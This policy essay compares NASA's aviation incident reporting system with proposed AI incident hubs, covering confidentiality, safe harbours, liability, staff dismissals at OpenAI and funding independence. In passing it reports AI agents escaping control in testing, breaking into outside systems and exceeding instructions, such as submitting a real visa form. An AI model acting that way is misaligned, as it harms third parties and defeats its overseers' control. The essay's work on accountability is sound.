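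The FAA pays for ASRS and NASA runs it. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence. The FAA may not ask NASA who was involved in a reported event, and NASA may not tell it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report:

1. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is.
2. If it describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts the organisation that can fix it, without naming the reporter.
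3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, and may phone a reporter to clarify details.
4. They remove all identifying information, return the part of the form that carries the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.
5. Reports chosen for full analysis go into a public database.

The FAA gives pilots an incentive to report. It can still record a pilot's violation, but it will impose no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

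NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by December 2023. Intake rose from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, which suggests aviation workers trust the system, though growth in air travel probably explains some of the rise. NBAA (2012), a trade association for business aviation, quotes the programme's director as saying the programme had never violated a reporter's confidentiality in a million reports. That is the programme's own account, but it is easier to believe because NASA destroys the originals, so no court or thief can obtain them afterwards.

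### What the aviation system cannot do

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not check whether the reports are true. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure. NASA can take in about 408 reports every working day partly because it does not verify them. AIID's editors, who do assess the evidence behind each entry, have been adding 50 or 60 incidents a month.

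ASRS can't produce rates either, because people choose whether to report. In 2020 it received 65,656 reports, 39% fewer than in 2019. The pandemic had grounded many flights, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer. The FAA recommends using the data to identify hazards that deserve further study.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but can't compel anyone to report or order anyone to fix a problem. By the end of 2023 it had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports, and airports, manufacturers and agencies chose whether to act on them. Under FAA's *Business Rules*, filing with ASRS does not excuse anyone from reports that other directives require.

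### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FAA's waiver is valuable because the FAA can take away a pilot's licence. AI engineers have no licence to lose, but they fear their employers, and the companies fear private lawsuits. A regulator's promise not to impose its own penalties would not protect engineers from their employers or companies from lawsuits.

Anonymity is also harder to arrange for AI incidents. Removing the names from a report protects a pilot because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, estimates that there are roughly five leading AI laboratories. An account of an agent that lost its practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one could identify the company even with every name removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents,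 suggests replacing free text with broad categories that would each contain a fair number of reports. That would protect reporters better, but NASA regards the free-text narratives in ASRS as an exceptionally rich source for research, so an AI version without them would lose much of what makes ASRS useful.

Aviation also has compulsory reporting and independent accident investigators alongside its voluntary channel. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the researcher Chatzipanagiotis, who argues that the EU's AI Act should adopt from aviation both the separation of reporting from liability and the independent investigation authorities. Without such investigators, nobody would be responsible for checking the reports sent to a voluntary AI channel.

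### The argument that records become evidence

McGregor, AIID's founder, thinks the threat of lawsuits is the main reason companies have not joined him in collecting incidents. A plaintiff must show harm to win damages, and an incident record by definition describes harm. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, so the companies that understand AI failures best have the strongest reason not to write them down.

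McGregor adds a political explanation for why governments have not filled the gap. Most people accept that companies and the public both benefit when a government publishes software flaws, but a government that collects records of harm may expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its power to publish data on dangerous products, and companies still contest that power. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as security incidents, and extend the collection to other harms once they have the staff and experience. He advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that staff can fix a fault without creating new evidence of liability.

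There is some evidence for McGregor's view of companies' motives. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that in cyber insurance, insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that investigators' findings get buried because they might prove negligence. But this evidence comes from computer security, where he expects reporting to be easiest, so starting there may reduce opposition to a government database without making companies much more candid. His advice to companies has a similar limit. A rule that agents must not write to outside websites would help the company that adopts it, but competitors would not learn which failure prompted it.

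California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a partial test of McGregor's argument, and it supports it. The state relies on OpenAI's own statement that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could give that figure only because it had looked for such events and kept records, and a company that had looked less hard would have had less to admit.

But OpenAI gave the figure to an attorney general who was already investigating the Hugging Face breach, which the victim had made public. Keeping no records would not have kept the company out of court. California also complains about how little OpenAI handed over, so disclosing little hurt the company legally too. It also did not help OpenAI that the main event was a security incident.

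Starting with security would also leave out the German wiki and the visa applications, where agents exceeded their instructions without breaking into anything. McGregor's advice is therefore more useful for working out what a legislature might agree on than for getting companies to report this year's most instructive cases.

### Safe harbours and the negligence objection

GovAI wants governments to test safe harbours, which are legal protection for good-faith reports. Proposals differ in whom they protect. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, discusses protection for outside researchers who find a flaw and disclose it responsibly. Protecting these researchers is the easiest to defend because they did not cause the flaw.

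Protecting the developer is more controversial. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, proposes in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* shielding companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they participate in good faith.

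The objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that a company could cause serious harm through carelessness, report it promptly and escape the consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a plan for governing advanced AI, treats liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor" as the backstop for the plan's other obligations. Without that liability, victims would bear the losses from an incentive meant to help everyone else.

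A simple calculation shows what each side is arguing about. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it will cost $2 million in fines and lawsuits. If the company stays silent and someone exposes it, the cost will be $10 million. If money were the only consideration, the company would report only when it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%:

threshold = cost of reporting ÷ cost of exposed silence = 2 ÷ 10

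A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $500,000 would lower the threshold to 5%. A law that raised the cost of staying silent and being found out to $40 million would also lower it to 5%, without taking anything from victims. But heavy penalties for silence apply only to what a company knows, so they could discourage it from searching its records, whereas a safe harbour makes it less costly to find something. Both approaches work better when exposure is likely, which depends on investigators, victims and employees being willing to speak.

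The design of the safe harbour matters more than whether one exists. If a law protected only the report itself, a plaintiff could still sue over the event using logs, witnesses and the victim's own records, but could not quote the company's account of its mistakes. This would answer most of the negligence objection, unlike a law that cancelled liability for the event.

ASRS protects the report, and the FAA also waives penalties for the violation, but the conditions for the waiver exclude the worst cases. Applied to AI companies, those conditions would have ruled out several of the reports of 2026. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency 29 days after recording the Medicare portal breach, and the deadline is ten days. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip nine days after finding it, which would have qualified only if the company could not reasonably have found it sooner.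 The Hugging Face breach would probably be excluded as an accident, because it damaged an outside party. The requirement of five years without a violation suits a person better than a company, because a large developer that runs agents millions of times would soon have a violation on its record.

European aviation law shows that a system can require people to report and still protect them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes how EU Regulation 376/2014 combines compulsory and voluntary reports with the removal of identifying details and a *just culture*, which does not punish people for honest mistakes. The paper proposes something similar for reports under the AI Act. But aviation protects the people who report, and whether to extend that protection to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a separate decision.

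### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The case matters to hubs because Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints an account from *The Wall Street Journal*, traces the dismissals to a 1 September news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, after which the company began looking for the source of the leak. In September, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators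 named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' public letter and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It has not said publicly what that breach was. It told the *Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

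The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says the company told him, without details and never in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that supplied two of the three investigators. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but says he first removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself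 was not the problem.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't disclose, and a company is entitled to protect unreleased model designs. But even if the dismissals were justified, remaining staff can't tell which conversations are safe. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, though this is one side's report and no published survey could confirm it. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls those rules a key early test of the company's assurances.

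A company can specify in writing what its staff should not share with outsiders. In early autumn, Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" and that its employees should share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. An Anthropic employee can therefore know in advance what to leave out, much as a pilot knows the FAA's four conditions before filing a report.

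OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) lets employees report to an "outside authority" without telling the company, and protects them from retaliation if they do so in good faith. The authorities it lists are regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other government bodies. The policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An engineer could therefore describe an incident to California's attorney general with the policy's protection, but would risk dismissal for sending the same account to AIID or Transluce. In the European Union, the law also protects public disclosure by staff in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time.

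A hub run by volunteers or a nonprofit can't change this by promising anonymity. It can delete a reporter's name from its files, but not the messages on the reporter's phone. It could help more by telling potential reporters, before they send anything, which bodies they can legally approach and what their employer's published policy says. It could record the event once an official body has made it public.

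### Who pays

Money can influence a hub without anyone giving an order. The table compares the main sources.

| Who pays | Example | Likely pressure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | The laboratories' agreement to share threats with each other | To avoid embarrassing members | Unclear from public information |
| Government | ASRS | To give the regulator names | Rules bar the FAA from asking and NASA from telling |
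| Security vendors | Manifold's ledger; the Agent Incident Registry | To make agents look alarming | The registry quotes a source for every record |
| Donors | AIID; Transluce; IAPS | To follow donors' priorities | IAPS refuses money from for-profit organisations |

Some AI developers have a private hub of sorts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about exploitable flaws, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement covers little of what people usually mean by an AI incident, and outsiders don't know how often the companies use it.

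Published policies on conflicts of interest differ in strictness. IAPS relies entirely on nonprofit foundations and individual donors. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, allows some company money, but its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of the annual total. Under the policy, FAR.AI keeps the right to publish anything that isn't confidential, and it says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may delay publication to prevent harm, for instance until a weakness is fixed, but not to protect a company from commercial damage.

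Transluce, a nonprofit with a published independence policy, sought $11 million in a year from a variety of sources. In its fundraising appeal, it argued that laboratories have an inherent conflict of interest when they analyse their own systems in private. A 10% cap on developer funding, like FAR.AI's, would let an organisation of that size take $1.1 million a year from developers, which could pay for several staff.

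Caps on revenue also miss other kinds of support, such as the Hugging Face investigators' free use of OpenAI's models. Access can matter more than money, because an investigator who loses it may have nothing to investigate. Transluce published its two full reports on rogue agents in September, and by November it had an agreement to assess OpenAI from the inside that limits what it may publish. This doesn't show that either group softened a finding. But a hub's entry on a company could state whether the hub had a contract, free services or special access from that company at the time.

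Membership fees could also fund the hub. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests combining fees with a rule that members receive other companies' reports only if they submit their own. That would give companies a reason to report besides goodwill, though the agenda lists antitrust law and contracts among the obstacles to sharing.

The FAA funds ASRS even though the system is designed to keep reporters' names from it, so a funder's interest need not decide how a hub behaves. The arrangement works because the rules on names are public and because NASA, which runs ASRS, has its own standing and budget. A small nonprofit that depended on one agency or laboratory would find it harder to refuse its funder's request for names.

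### Standing beside the official channels

An unofficial hub has no power to grant immunity or demand records, but it can make its work easy to check and to connect with official reports. Six design choices would help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Published inclusion rules let an outsider see why an event is missing, and AIID's guide sets its rules out in detail. There is little evidence that such rules make editors consistent, since MIT's pilot did not test the decision to accept an incident. AIID could have two people screen each report, as NASA does, or perhaps only a random sample, and publish how often they agreed. The rules also need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises officials to review submissions frequently for unforeseen risks and change the criteria accordingly.

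*Source and confidence labels* show whether an entry rests on a court finding, a company's statement or a volunteer's guess. Transluce's "Model and operator unknown" is a good example because it appears in the summary. The evidence that separate warnings fail is stronger than the evidence that labels work. Headlines about Tesla crashes, and others about tens of thousands of AI incidents, left out caveats that the original sources had included. A hub should therefore put the label in the title and in the downloadable data, so that people who copy the entry are more likely to copy the label too.

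Some evidence from aviation supports a *right of reply*. When NASA passed on a report about confusing taxi instructions at Charlotte airport in 2023, the airport found that the actual problem was a ramp controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. In another case, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots might misread in bad weather. NASA selected both cases as successes, so they may not be typical. An AI hub could send a draft entry to the company and publish it after a fixed period, such as five working days, with the company's reply beside it if there is one. This would let the company correct mistakes without letting it delay publication. The hub should first warn people who may still be in danger.

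A *corrections log* records what changed, when and why. Anthropic's revised explanation of its models' break-ins and the wrong date for the Medicare breach show the need for one. There is almost no evidence that logs reach people who saw the first version. A hub could test its log by checking, a month after a correction, how many news stories and other databases still carried the old version. Confidentiality makes corrections harder. Once NASA has returned the reporter's name and destroyed the original, it can no longer phone that person with a question. A hub that promises the same protection has to ask its questions before it does this.

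*Shared identifiers* have the strongest support. Software flaws kept usable ID numbers even when the US government's analysis of them fell months behind. Matching reports of the same event can also add information, as it does in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated someone else's. This is possible only if the people running the database can tell that two reports concern the same collision. *FLARE-AI* notes that in computer security, the CERT Coordination Center publishes its notices in a common machine-readable format so that other tools can process them. *FLARE-AI* also finds that efforts to catalogue AI incidents and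 vulnerabilities are still fragmented.

*Links to official filings* let readers compare what a company told the public with what it told a court or regulator. The nearest precedent is the National Performance on Dams Program, a US database of dam failures and other dam incidents. According to Wei and Heim, it combines material from several federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections, and government and industry engineers helped write the guidelines for its notification system. They present it as an example of the support an AI database would need, but do not measure whether it has made dams safer. They also found that most of AIID's leading contributors came from civil society rather than companies or government. Until that changes, AIID's editors will have to find the official documents themselves and attach them to the right incidents.
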